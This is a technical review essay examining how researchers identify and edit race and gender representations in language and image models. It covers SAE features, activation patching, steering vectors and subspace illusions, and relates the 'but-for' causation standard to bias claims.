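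A separate test, Winogender, gives better evidence about gender. It has 720 sentences in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and in 240 of them the right answer goes against the stereotype for an occupation. Removing features chosen by attribution raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6 to 79.6 percent, and on the whole set from 78.5 to 81.4 percent. However, all four ways of choosing features produced nearly equal gains, including correlation, which had not reduced gender bias in the profession task. The gain may therefore have little to do with which features the researchers chose.

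### Independent or entangled

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition are "mechanistically independent", but they also conclude that racial bias is "deeply entangled" with recognition, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim.

The best edit is weaker evidence for independence than it looks, because the two tasks are not equally sensitive to damage. A distinctive name is strong evidence of race, so a model could give the right label a much lower probability and still choose it. The word "carpenter" is hardly any evidence, so a small disturbance could change the answer. An edit that weakened one shared representation of race might therefore change the answers about professions long before it changed those about names. Comparing label probabilities as well as final answers would be a fairer test.

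Of the most influential features that Shan and Mueller removed, the five they describe are active on numbers and dates, computer code and technical prose. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with particular groups. This is possible, but the prompts contained no technical prose. They did contain lists and strict formatting rules, so the features may help the model follow the format or settle on a default label. Removing the features could then spread the answers more evenly without affecting any stereotype.

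The result also depends on word order. When Shan and Mueller repeated the analysis with the label put before the word, every edit for race lowered accuracy on names and raised bias. This is a somewhat different test, because attribution now picks out features that affect the choice of word rather than the label. Still, if racial stereotypes about professions had their own mechanism, at least one of the edits should find it in both formats.

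The edit that reduced accuracy by 14.5 percent damaged recognition without reducing bias, whereas the best edit reduced bias and largely preserved recognition, so recognition and bias can't depend on exactly the same features. But the features in the damaging edit came from the profession task, which suggests that Gemma uses some of the same features to assign a race to a profession and to a name. Partial overlap fits these results better than either independence or deep entanglement.

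### Reducing bias by strengthening race

These edits all remove something, but Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, reduced bias by making a model more likely to represent race. They studied Llama 3 with and without alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Some prompts asked openly whether the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver". Others asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", without mentioning race.

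In the 70-billion-parameter version, alignment reduced agreement with the open statements from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. But in the pairing task, it raised the share of answers that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. A share of 50 percent would mean no preference. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake in place of "black" and "white", the share was 38.5 percent.

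Sun and colleagues think the aligned model reads "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racial bias has no effect. To check, they copied a smaller model's activations for the two words into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model pushed the answer towards colour, and those from the unaligned model had little effect.

They then strengthened the racial reading in the small aligned model in two ways. Replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the biased share from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Replacements in early layers worked best, and those after layer 18 did little. Further training on 431 examples in which the two words referred to race reduced the share to 42.4 percent. The paper's introduction credits this drop of 54.9 percentage points to injected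 activations, but it came from the training.

The smaller drop is cleaner evidence because the training examples also contained statements about unequal treatment at work, so the model may have learned to talk about discrimination as well as to read "black" as a race. The size of the original bias is also disputable. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial. Someone who thinks the model was really pairing colours with objects could argue that the edit changed what the question was about.

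The training did not make open bias worse. Retraining only the early layers reduced agreement with openly biased statements from 61.1 to 11.5 percent. But after retraining of all the layers, or only the late ones, the model failed to give a clear answer about 17 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent before.

If a model suppresses stereotypes only when it represents race, then erasing race could also remove the suppression. The associations among other words, like those Gonen and Goldberg found around "nurse", would remain. Such suppression would fit the simulated trials of Cyberey and colleagues, in which stating that a defendant was Black lowered conviction rates. Erasure need not always backfire, though. Karvonen and Marks closed gaps in hiring by clamping race, but those gaps favoured Black candidates and may themselves have come from training against bias. Erasure would then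 remove an overcorrection rather than a stereotype.

### A race feature in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a single feature that mixes recognition with stereotypes. They ran two Gemma 2 models on hospital discharge notes for patients who had reported their race as Black or white, and looked for the features that best predicted a patient's race. Only 4.3 percent of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature whose description referred to the term "African-American".

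The feature was active on "Black" and "African-American". In the smaller model it was also active on premature labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients. It was active on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police as well. Ahsan and Wallace saw similar associations in the larger Gemma model and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

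How they chose the feature may partly explain the mixture. In notes that rarely mention race, a feature that is also active on things correlated with race will often predict race better than one that is active only on words for race. The smaller Gemma model has another feature described simply as the presence of the term "African-American", so the mixed feature is not its only representation of race.

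Ahsan and Wallace turned the feature up while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. The models also had to name each patient's race, and after the edit they answered Black in 100 and 78 percent of cases, respectively. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason. Turning up a feature for "white" lowered the share of "Yes" answers by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one, though this feature came from later layers because Ahsan and Wallace found no suitable one in the middle layers.

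This is alarming, but it has at least two explanations. The model may have inferred that the patient was Black and then applied a stereotype. Or the edit may have conveyed violence directly, since the feature is also active on gunshot wounds and altercations, and editing it changes the signals for race and violence together.

Ahsan and Wallace next removed the feature while the models invented patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

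| Condition | Model | No edit | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Here the edit did better than the instruction. But the models had to name a race, and removing a feature for the word "Black" makes that word less likely even if the model still links the condition with Black patients.

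Realistic tasks gave a different result. The models read notes about real patients, each described as African-American in one version and white in the other, and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. Changing the race raised the log-odds of "Yes" by 0.15 for cocaine abuse, 0.18 for high blood pressure and 0.51 for fibroids, which multiplies the odds for fibroids by about 1.7. In a fourth task, about prescribing pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

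This time Ahsan and Wallace removed all the features they could find for race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure, and did not change in the other three tests. Removing such features in five layers at once worked no better. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, though it overcorrected for cocaine.

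Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex notes the model's representation of race is more spread out and mixed with clinical concepts. The edits also began only in the middle layers, by which point the word "African-American" may already have changed how the model represents the rest of the note.

### Off-target effects

An edit can also change biases that seem unrelated to its target. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported an early test of this on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. The researchers steered 29 features, one at a time, and measured nine kinds of bias with BBQ, the question set that Siddique and colleagues later used. Moving a feature called "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 on their scale raised gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent.

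The feature's name is easy to misread. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) lists all 29 features, and the ones about gender concern norms, roles, stereotypes and bias. None of the 29 is for recognizing that someone is a woman or represents Black or white identity. The test therefore has little bearing on whether recognition and stereotypes are separate, but it does show that the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to what the feature does.

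Part of the effect on age may come from BBQ's unanswerable questions, since an edit that makes a model more willing to guess could raise several bias scores at once. Steering with two features for neutrality and balance lowered all nine scores. Prompting can also have off-target effects. When Anthropic prompted the same model with moderate views for or against abortion, it gave anti-immigration answers 16 percent of the time with one prompt and 51 percent with the other.

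Shan and Mueller's later results include larger side effects. They also prompted Gemma for the level of education that goes with each profession, and compared the answers with US labour statistics. Removing the attribution features for gender and professions lowered the gender bias score by 3.5 percent but moved the answers about education 34 percent further from the statistics. The equivalent edit for race moved them 19 percent further.

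Edits aimed at education also had side effects. Removing the features that correlated with education levels brought the answers about education 31 percent closer to the statistics and reduced gender bias by 4 percent, but raised racial bias by 3 percent. Removing the attribution features instead lowered both gender and racial bias by almost 10 percent, but worsened performance on the original task, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for nearly everything, including every teacher. Someone who checked only the race and gender scores would have missed this failure.

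### Separate answers for gender and race

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared gender and race in one model, OLMo 7B. When they asked it to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, it described a woman 94 percent of the time. They then took part of the model's activation for "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and substituted it for the same part at the last token of the disease's name, in layer 18. When they inserted it at double strength or more, the model described every patient as a man.

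The activation from the word "prostate", which implies a man without stating it, worked just as well. It also worked outside medicine, changing the model's continuation from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences such as "The nurse was fired because".

For gender, recognition seems fairly compact and easy to control, at least in this model. It is less certain that recognition is separate from stereotypes. The "prostate" result overrode the stereotype about nurses by supplying a gender, which does not show that the stereotype was removed. The Winogender result is more direct evidence that a model can rely less on stereotypes without losing other abilities, and none of Shan and Mueller's gender edits reduced accuracy on names when the label came after the name. Researchers can probably reduce some gender stereotypes and keep recognition, but the reductions so far are modest, and an edit that passes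 one test may leave many associations in place.

Race was harder to change than gender in OLMo. Both early and middle layers affected it, and replacing activations in a single layer worked less well than it had for gender. Replacing them in several neighbouring layers helped, but did not match the results for gender.

The two attributes also differed when Ahsan and colleagues asked a model whether patients with anxiety were at risk of depression. Editing the model's activations to make a patient female instead of male raised the share of "Yes" answers by 3.5 percentage points, and stating the gender in the prompt raised it by 3.6. Between Black and white patients, the difference was 8.3 points with the edit and 4.3 with the stated label. The edit's estimated effect varied a lot between prompts, so the gap between 8.3 and 4.3 could be chance, but it is also consistent with the edit conveying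 more than the label does.

For race, no edit described here clearly separates recognition from stereotypes. Shan and Mueller's best result depends on the order of the words in the prompt, and Ahsan and Wallace's feature is active on both "African-American" and "incarceration". A cleaner separation may still be possible, because there is a feature for the term alone that researchers could test. But if Sun and colleagues are right, researchers also have to preserve whatever links recognition of race to a model's restraint. An edit could break that link even if the model still passes a test of name recognition.

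## Race and gender directions in image models

The side effects of an edit are easier to see in an image model than in a language model. If a researcher moves a face along a "gender" direction and the hair, make-up and apparent age change along with the jaw, anyone can see the extra changes in the picture. When an edit along a "race" direction turns a language model's "No" into a "Yes", the answer doesn't show what else the edit changed.

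A face generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture of someone who does not exist. Researchers can look for directions among these codes, as they do among activations.

### Make-up, beards and hair

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, wanted to know whether a smile detector also responds to irrelevant features, such as beards. They used celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, including "Young" and "Heavy Makeup". For each attribute, they trained a linear classifier to separate the codes of 800 pictures that had it from those of 800 that did not, and used the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary to represent the attribute.

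They balanced the two sides so that men and smiling people were equally common on both. Even so, moving a face along the make-up direction sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. The mouth stayed nearly the same, yet the smile detector's output sometimes changed. The cause may have been the make-up, or the beard or hair that changed with it.

The "Young" direction often changed hair colour or baldness too, which Denton and colleagues considered appropriate. They treated a change of hair as part of looking younger, but as a side effect of wearing make-up. This distinction is sensible, but it comes from the researchers because, as they point out, the latent space contains no model of what causes what.

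They decided not to compute a direction from the label "Male". The celebrities showed a narrow range of gender expression, so the direction would have altered a particular set of features that people commonly read as signs of gender. They thought presenting the results would risk endorsing the view that women and men should look a certain way. They recommend that researchers manipulate only observable features, such as beards.

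### Directions that hold other features fixed

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, varied gender, skin tone and hair length and tried to separate them. They generated 5,000 faces, paid people to rate each one, and fitted a linear model that predicted each rating from the code that generated the face. At first, moving along the hair-length direction towards shorter hair also made faces look more masculine.

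They fixed this by removing each direction's component along the directions for the other attributes, which left it perpendicular to them. Moving along the adjusted hair direction leaves the linear model's gender score unchanged. People may still see a change in gender, since the score only approximates what they see, but in this case the unwanted change disappeared. The skin-tone direction hardly needed adjusting.

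Balakrishnan and colleagues then made 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each face on several attributes, including age, make-up and facial hair. The researchers used these ratings, not the generator's settings, as the true values. In one set, the generator was supposed to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, so the face counted as a man.

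The ratings showed that lengthening a man's hair still often gave him a beard. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which the researchers noticed only after they had collected the ratings. They could correct statistically for beards, which the raters had scored, but not for earrings.

Balakrishnan and colleagues used the generated faces to test two programs that classify people by gender. On photographs of members of parliament, both programs made many more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with anyone else, as an earlier study had found with commercial systems. On the generated faces, skin tone had almost no effect, but the programs made more mistakes with short-haired women. Almost no light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs had short hair, so the comparison on those photographs mixed the effects of skin tone and hair length.

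### What it means to hold hair length fixed

Given this result, engineers should add more short-haired women to the training data, not just more dark-skinned women. The programs may still treat dark-skinned women worse than light-skinned women in practice, because they will misclassify dark-skinned women more often in any population where those women more often have short hair. Someone who regards hairstyle as part of how people present their race could say that holding it fixed removes part of the effect of race.

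The difficulty is greater for gender because people tell women and men apart partly by hair length. Suppose a generator turns a man with short hair into a woman with equally short hair. The length is the same, but only the man's hair fits a common expectation about gender. If the generator lengthens the woman's hair, both fit the expectation, but the length is different. The two sides in *Bostock* disagreed over the same kind of choice.

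Researchers can therefore use perpendicular directions to ask how a classifier responds to other visible signs of gender at a given hair length, but not to learn what gender is apart from hair. The first question is clear, but it has a different answer from the question of how the classifier treats typical women and typical men. Balakrishnan and colleagues recognize the same issue with earrings, whose relevance to the definition of gender they say depends on the culture.

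### Steering a text-to-image model

Most current image generators work from a written prompt. A diffusion model begins with random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture appears. At each step, cross-attention layers bring information from the prompt into different parts of the picture. *EquiSteer* describes a way to edit the output of these layers so that a prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" produces equal numbers of women and men.

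The method treats gender as binary. Its contrast set combines nine male phrases, such as "a man" and "two men", and nine matching female ones with 14 contexts, such as "smiling" and "on a beach". This gives 126 pairs for each direction, male to female and female to male. The developers compute a separate vector for every cross-attention layer and every step. To generate a picture, the program then does the following:

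1. Check whether the prompt already states a gender. At the first step, measure how strongly each part of the picture points along the gender vectors in one chosen layer, and take the highest value. If it passes a threshold, leave the picture alone.
2. Otherwise, choose "male" or "female" at random with equal probability.
3. Erase whatever lies along either gender vector.
4. Add the chosen vector, at the strength typical of prompts that state that gender.
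5. Rescale the result to its original length, and repeat steps 3 to 5 in every layer as the picture develops.

Without the check in step 1, the program often overrode the gender stated in prompts such as "a photo of a male nurse". Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, followed the stated gender about 99 percent of the time when the check was used.

In that model, the edit raised the share of men among nurses from 0.7 to 43 percent and the share of women among CEOs from 3 to 48 percent. Over eight professions, the average distance from an even split fell from 40 percentage points to 5. But a later test in the same paper, with the same default threshold and a smaller sample of 100 pictures per profession, left a distance of 25 points. The sample size can't explain a difference that large, so the 5-point figure may be optimistic. The edit also brought the newer models SDXL and SANA closer to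 an even split in both tests, leaving distances of 8 to 15 points.

The two phrases in each pair differ only in gender, but the pictures the model makes from them probably differ in other ways too. If the model usually gives "a woman" long hair and make-up, the vector will tend to encode those as well. The developers checked whether the pictures still matched their prompts and looked realistic, and found little change. Neither check would reliably show whether steering towards "female" also made people younger or changed their clothes.

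*Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) describes a more suitable test. The test generates pictures from prompts that state different genders, uses another model to answer questions about each picture, and measures whether the mix of ages or ethnicities changes. Researchers could apply the same measurement to pictures made with and without a steering vector.

### Steering race

For race, *EquiSteer* uses five categories and aims for 20 percent of each. Two people labelled a sample of 50 pictures for each column of the table below, without knowing which ones the program had edited.

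| Perceived race | SDXL, no edit | SDXL, edited | SANA, no edit | SANA, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 68% | 16% | 66% | 15% |
| Black | 3% | 32% | 0% | 22% |
| Asian | 3% | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| Indian | 8% | 24% | 0% | 28% |
| Latino | 18% | 9% | 11% | 14% |

The edit clearly ended the dominance of white faces. But the Latino share in SDXL fell by half, contrary to the paper's claim that the edit raised every minority's share to at least 14 percent. There were so few pictures that this drop could be due to chance.

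The human labels are valuable because the automatic ones were poor. The main results for race come from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and CLIP agreed with the human labels only about half the time. Measured against GPT-4o's labels, CLIP recognized 26 percent of the white people in SDXL's pictures and 5 percent of those in SANA's. It therefore undercounted white people in the unedited pictures and so understated how much the edit had changed them.

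Human labels also complicate the gender results. In the SANA sample, the share of women fell from 36 to 24 percent after the edit, when a successful edit should have brought it close to half. The 36 percent figure pools professions that the model depicted as nearly all male or all female, so it hides a severe imbalance in the unedited images.

The edit made SDXL slightly less likely to follow prompts that stated a race. It produced the requested race 89 percent of the time without the edit and 86 percent with it. The directions also seemed to interfere with one another. When the developers steered gender and race together in SANA, the average distance from the racial target was 7.4 points, and it rose to 11.1 when they added age and body type. They conclude that no attribute became materially worse, which is true of SDXL but understates the change in SANA. Both SANA figures are still well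 below the unedited model's 23.7.

### "Steering" with a phrase

Researchers also use "steering" to mean conditioning a model on text, which doesn't involve computing a "race" or "gender" direction from a contrast set. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026), Azizi, Razmara and colleagues tested SteerViT, a model that receives a picture and a phrase and marks the part of the picture that the phrase describes. The phrase enters a fixed vision network through six added layers. An adjustable setting controls how strongly those layers act, and at zero the phrase has no effect.

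The researchers showed the model grids of four faces. When a grid had two women and two men, the model selected a man for "the person" 84.6 percent of the time. With steering off, its attention fell most on a man only 45.5 percent of the time, so the preference came from the added layers. In the captions used to train those layers, gender-neutral words referred to a man 63 percent of the time. The preference did not grow steadily with steering strength. At 30 percent strength, in grids of computer-generated people, the model selected a woman for "the person" 74 percent of the time.

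A woman was selected 25 to 28 percentage points more often in response to phrases for jobs stereotyped as female than to phrases for jobs stereotyped as male. Among four people of different races, the Black person was selected 9.2 points more often in response to words for criminals than to words for occupations, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 17 points. This racial gap was 4.7 points with photographs of real faces and 2.6 points in real group photographs.

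In grids of four computer-generated women of different races, the model selected the Black woman for "the man" 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The women were supposed to differ only in race, but another model found that the Black women tended to have shorter hair. Differences in hair, background brightness and how masculine each face looked explained little of the effect. With real faces, where hair length was balanced, the model selected the Black woman for "the man" 38 percent of the time. The bias therefore remained, but its size depended heavily on the pictures.

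Azizi and colleagues used a form of interchange intervention to locate the bias. They gave the phrase they were testing to the last two added layers and "the person" to all the earlier ones. This reproduced 93 percent of the gap for crime words and 98 percent of the excess selection of Black women as "the man".

Erasing race and gender directions from the representation of the phrase made the model select men whatever the phrase was. Given "the woman", it selected a woman only about 5 percent of the time. The gap between jobs stereotyped as female and male nearly vanished, but only because the model had stopped responding to gender, much as Gemma's hiring bias vanished when Gemma rejected everyone.

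The paper's own fix, SafeSteer, retrains the added layers to spread attention evenly when a phrase gives no visible reason to prefer one person over another. It also lets the model point to no one.

| Test | Even-handed result | Original | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The person" selects a woman, real faces | 50% | 15.4% | 39.7% |
| "The man" selects the Black woman, generated faces | 25% | 75.6% | 29.4% |
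| Extra selection of the Black person for crime words, generated faces | 0 points | 9.2 points | 1.4 points |

The improvement did not extend to every phrase or picture. For "the face", which was not in the retraining, the share of women fell from 28 to 19 percent. In real group photographs, the gap for crime words shrank only from 2.6 to 1.8 points. The model declined 99.8 percent of the time for sensitive words included in the retraining, but 62 percent for new ones.

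Azizi and colleagues let the model point to "the Black person" because they treat perceived race as visible. They trained it to decline "the Muslim" and "the criminal" because a person's appearance does not show whether they are either. This suits a model that has only pictures to work from, but it amounts to treating race as appearance.

### What people can check in pictures and in text

Viewers can catch mistakes in an edited picture that the researcher did not anticipate, such as a new beard. They are less reliable at judging race. The two people who labelled pictures for *EquiSteer* agreed on nearly every person's gender but on only about 80 percent of the races. Viewers may also rely on a feature that the researcher wants to exclude. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), which collected more than 500,000 human judgements of generated faces, warns that people deciding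 whether two pictures show the same person may rely on near-identical hairstyles.

Denton et al. and Balakrishnan et al. edited pictures of faces and then ran a separate classifier on them. The edited face is a cue, like a name on a résumé. Viewers can confirm what the cue looks like to people, but they cannot see what the classifier infers from it.

Editing a language model's activations during a hiring decision gives researchers even less to inspect. They can ask the edited model to name the applicant's race, as Ahsan and Wallace did for patients. The answer may confirm that perceived race changed, but not that perceived class stayed the same.

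A closer equivalent to rating faces would be to apply the same edit while the model writes a description of the applicant. People who did not know which descriptions came from the edited model could rate each one for race, income, education and competence. Their ratings would reveal some of the extra changes, as the pictures do, but only indirectly, because the same edit might affect a description and a hiring decision differently.

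## What a changed output shows

Suppose a model rejects an applicant called Jamal Jones, but accepts him after a researcher moves the model's activations along a "race" direction. People could draw at least five conclusions from this, and the later ones in the table need much more evidence than the earlier ones.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The output is sensitive to this vector | The edit changes answers much more than random vectors of the same length do |
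| The model encodes race at this layer | The direction separates applicants by race in new texts and with new cues, even when their apparent class is the same |
| The model uses this encoding in ordinary operation | Decisions change when the encoding moves between values that real applications produce, and removing it weakens the effect of changing a name |
| The model discriminates by race | The effect appears in realistic decisions, amounts to unfair treatment, and comes from race under a stated definition |
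| The model would have treated Jamal differently if he had been white | The answer changes for his own application, and there is a good reason for each feature that changed and each that stayed fixed |

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a successful steering vector a "control handle". The vector can change the model's behaviour, but it may mix several concepts or work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. They also compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them and found that about half could be read as overstating that evidence. Some of these claims may just be loosely worded, since a verb such as "encodes" was enough for a claim to count as strong.

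A direction can change a decision without encoding race, as Fuentes and Mueller's expertise direction did. A model can also encode something that is hard to steer. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) computed directions for facts such as "Paris is part of France" in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. For plants and animals, they read the right category from the activations of one model, Qwen3 14B, 80 percent of the time. Editing along the same directions produced the intended answer only 12 percent of the time.

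Joshi and colleagues rank claims about single cases as the hardest to support. Rerunning Jamal's application after an edit is easy, but it doesn't show that the second run represents Jamal as a white applicant.

### Why a successful edit does not locate a concept

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a model represents something. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that this evidence can mislead when used alone. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a case in which seemingly excellent evidence of this kind led to a wrong conclusion.

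Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca 7B, an older model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. An earlier method had picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. Adding a difference in means at those heads made the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch made the same edit at random sets of 16 heads, they often saw no noticeable effect, so the chosen heads passed the usual control.

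Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the random heads now often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and about as well as editing every head. They also trained edits at 24 single heads picked at random. Five of these edits worked as well as editing the whole model, although none of those five heads separated true from false answers well. The random heads had failed earlier because the edits to them were poor, so their failure was not evidence that the chosen heads were special.

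A trained edit can work in many places in a model because the training adds its own information, in this case from pairs of true and false answers. If researchers trained an edit to make a model hire more Black applicants, the edit might work at almost any layer, so its success would not show that the edited layer normally represents race.

### Subspace illusions

An interchange intervention has less freedom, because it can only copy values from another input. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that it can mislead too. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers, and outputs x again:

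hidden numbers = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × (first) + 2 × (second) + 1 × (third)

Only the third hidden number carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but never affects the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the network runs on 1, and a researcher copies in values from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between the first two hidden numbers. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. An input of 5 would have produced the same output, but the third number has not changed. The edit used a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second number, which is always 0 in normal runs.

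A "race" subspace could work the same way. It might combine a trace of the applicant's name that later layers ignore with a dormant path that lowers hiring scores when activated. Swapping the subspace's contents would then reproduce the effect of changing the name, but through a different mechanism.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence about Mary and John at a shop that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". They trained a direction for the order of the two names in a component that seemed to play little part in the task. Swapping along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7 percent on average, while replacing the component's whole activation slightly strengthened it. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect later layers, the reduction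 fell to 13.5 percent. A direction from another location kept most of its effect in the same test, so the training method can also find directions that the model uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the method, which several of them had helped to develop. They regard such cases as ordinary facts about how networks spread information across many units. They add that the 46.7 percent edit made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time, which they count as a failure to find anything. This is a fair point about a task with one right answer, but it is less reassuring for research on bias, where a shift in probabilities can matter even if few answers change.

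They also argue that the test can reject good directions. When they apply it to the third hidden number in the small network, which clearly carries the signal, only a fifth of the effect remains. But they get this result because they leave the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, the full effect returns for both the good direction and the misleading one. Only one direction in that network affects the output, so the network is too small for the test to distinguish the two.

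Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing an intervention on a trained subspace with one that copies the entire activation. A full copy involves no training, so it shows what the network itself does with the difference between two inputs. On one benchmark, directions trained by distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as the full copy.

Part of a change can have a larger effect than the whole change because, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole change moves the output by 1 and the part along a trained direction moves it by 3, the rest of the change must move it by −2. So a large effect doesn't show that the direction isolates a concept especially well. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, a direction trained in the usual way moved the answer three times as far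 as replacing the review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this kind of excess by training the direction to match the real effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects.

Nguyen and Tan used the same search method and scored their race subspace by how often intervening on it produced the same answer as swapping the name. This score can hide an effect that is too large. Comparing the change in the probability of "Yes" with the change from a full copy would be more informative.

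### Different vectors and unreliable labels

Even an edit of the right size may not reveal what a vector represents. In the two-coordinate model, where the hiring score is the class coordinate, adding either (2, −0.6) or (0, −0.6) lowers the score by 0.6. One researcher could call the first vector "race" and another could call the second "class", and they could not tell from the hiring decisions who was right.

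Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this for small edits: if a direction has no effect on later layers, adding it to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged. They also tested steering for five traits, such as politeness, in two models, and found that adding random perpendicular vectors made little difference to the steered text. In one model, two vectors for sentiment had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but gave similar results. This could be because neither vector steered sentiment much, so the proof is more convincing than the experiment.

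The labels on sparse autoencoder features can be wrong. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested features of Llama 3.1 8B that another language model had labelled. One coffee feature worked well in English, German and Japanese. Another, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When they turned that feature down in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead. A feature labelled as race might similarly respond to the word "black" in "black coffee".

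The effect of steering also depended on its strength. When Ronge and colleagues asked the model to continue "My favorite sport is", it wrote about baseball. Turning up a tennis feature by one unit changed the answer to soccer, and it took two units to change it to tennis. Three features in different layers had identical labels but different effects. The researchers picked these examples to show that failures are easy to find, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

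Ronge and colleagues conclude that safety research should prioritize reliable control of outputs over interpreting features. They compare this to approving a drug based on trials, without knowing everything it does in the body. This approach is sensible for an employer who wants to close a hiring gap, provided that the employer also tests for side effects. But reliable control of outputs cannot support a claim that the model discriminates by race, because that claim depends on what the edited feature represents.

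### Tests that narrow the gap

Good controls can rule out many of these explanations. On Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues' edits succeeded 56 percent of the time, while random vectors of the same length succeeded 0.14 percent of the time, so general disruption can't explain their result. They also computed the directions from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on places in Asia and Africa, which shows that the directions were not just fitted to the examples used to compute them.

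Wang and Veitch's result shows that researchers must give a control the same chance to succeed as the edit it checks. If they train a race subspace, they should also train one after shuffling which names are labeled Black or white, because an untrained random subspace is too weak a control.

Testing a direction computed from names on cues that weren't used to compute it can show that it represents more than a response to those names. An edit may also change the output through a path that is dormant on natural inputs. To test for this, researchers can check whether edited activations stay within the range that real applications produce, and whether applicants who differ along the direction before any edit also get different decisions. They also need to measure how much paraphrasing alone changes the output, in case the model is reacting to wording.

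None of these tests rules out the possibility that the model is responding to class rather than race. Ruling that out requires contrast sets in which race varies while apparent class stays the same, and others in which class varies within a race. With all of this evidence, a researcher could reasonably say that a model uses an encoding of race in its decisions. To say that the model discriminates, they also need a view of what race includes and which treatment is unfair.

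### The but-for test and a vector edit

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that, under employment law, sex is a cause of a dismissal if the dismissal would not have happened "but for" the employee's sex. This test concerns a person's sex or race. A researcher who edits "race" in a model and reruns it is changing the model's activations, so the experiment only resembles a very clean version of the legal test.

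The legal test also allows for several causes. In the Court's example of a collision, one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, and each mistake was a but-for cause. Likewise, if a model rejects Jamal only because it combines his race with his short work history, his race is still a but-for cause. Since 1991, a worker can sometimes win by showing only that a protected trait was a "motivating factor", even if the outcome would have been the same without it. An edit that raises the probability of a "Yes" for Jamal without changing the answer might be closer to this standard.

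The law protects individuals, so equal treatment of groups on average is no defence. The Court cited an earlier case in which an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women tend to live longer. The policy treated women and men equally as groups, but it was unlawful because it made individual women pay more.

This is a problem for edits that only equalize averages. In the two-coordinate model, ordinary erasure closed the gap between the groups' average scores, but it put two applicants of the same class on opposite sides of zero because they belonged to different groups. If the employer hires anyone who scores above zero, only one of them now gets the job. Someone who holds class fixed would conclude that the edit had introduced discrimination against an individual.

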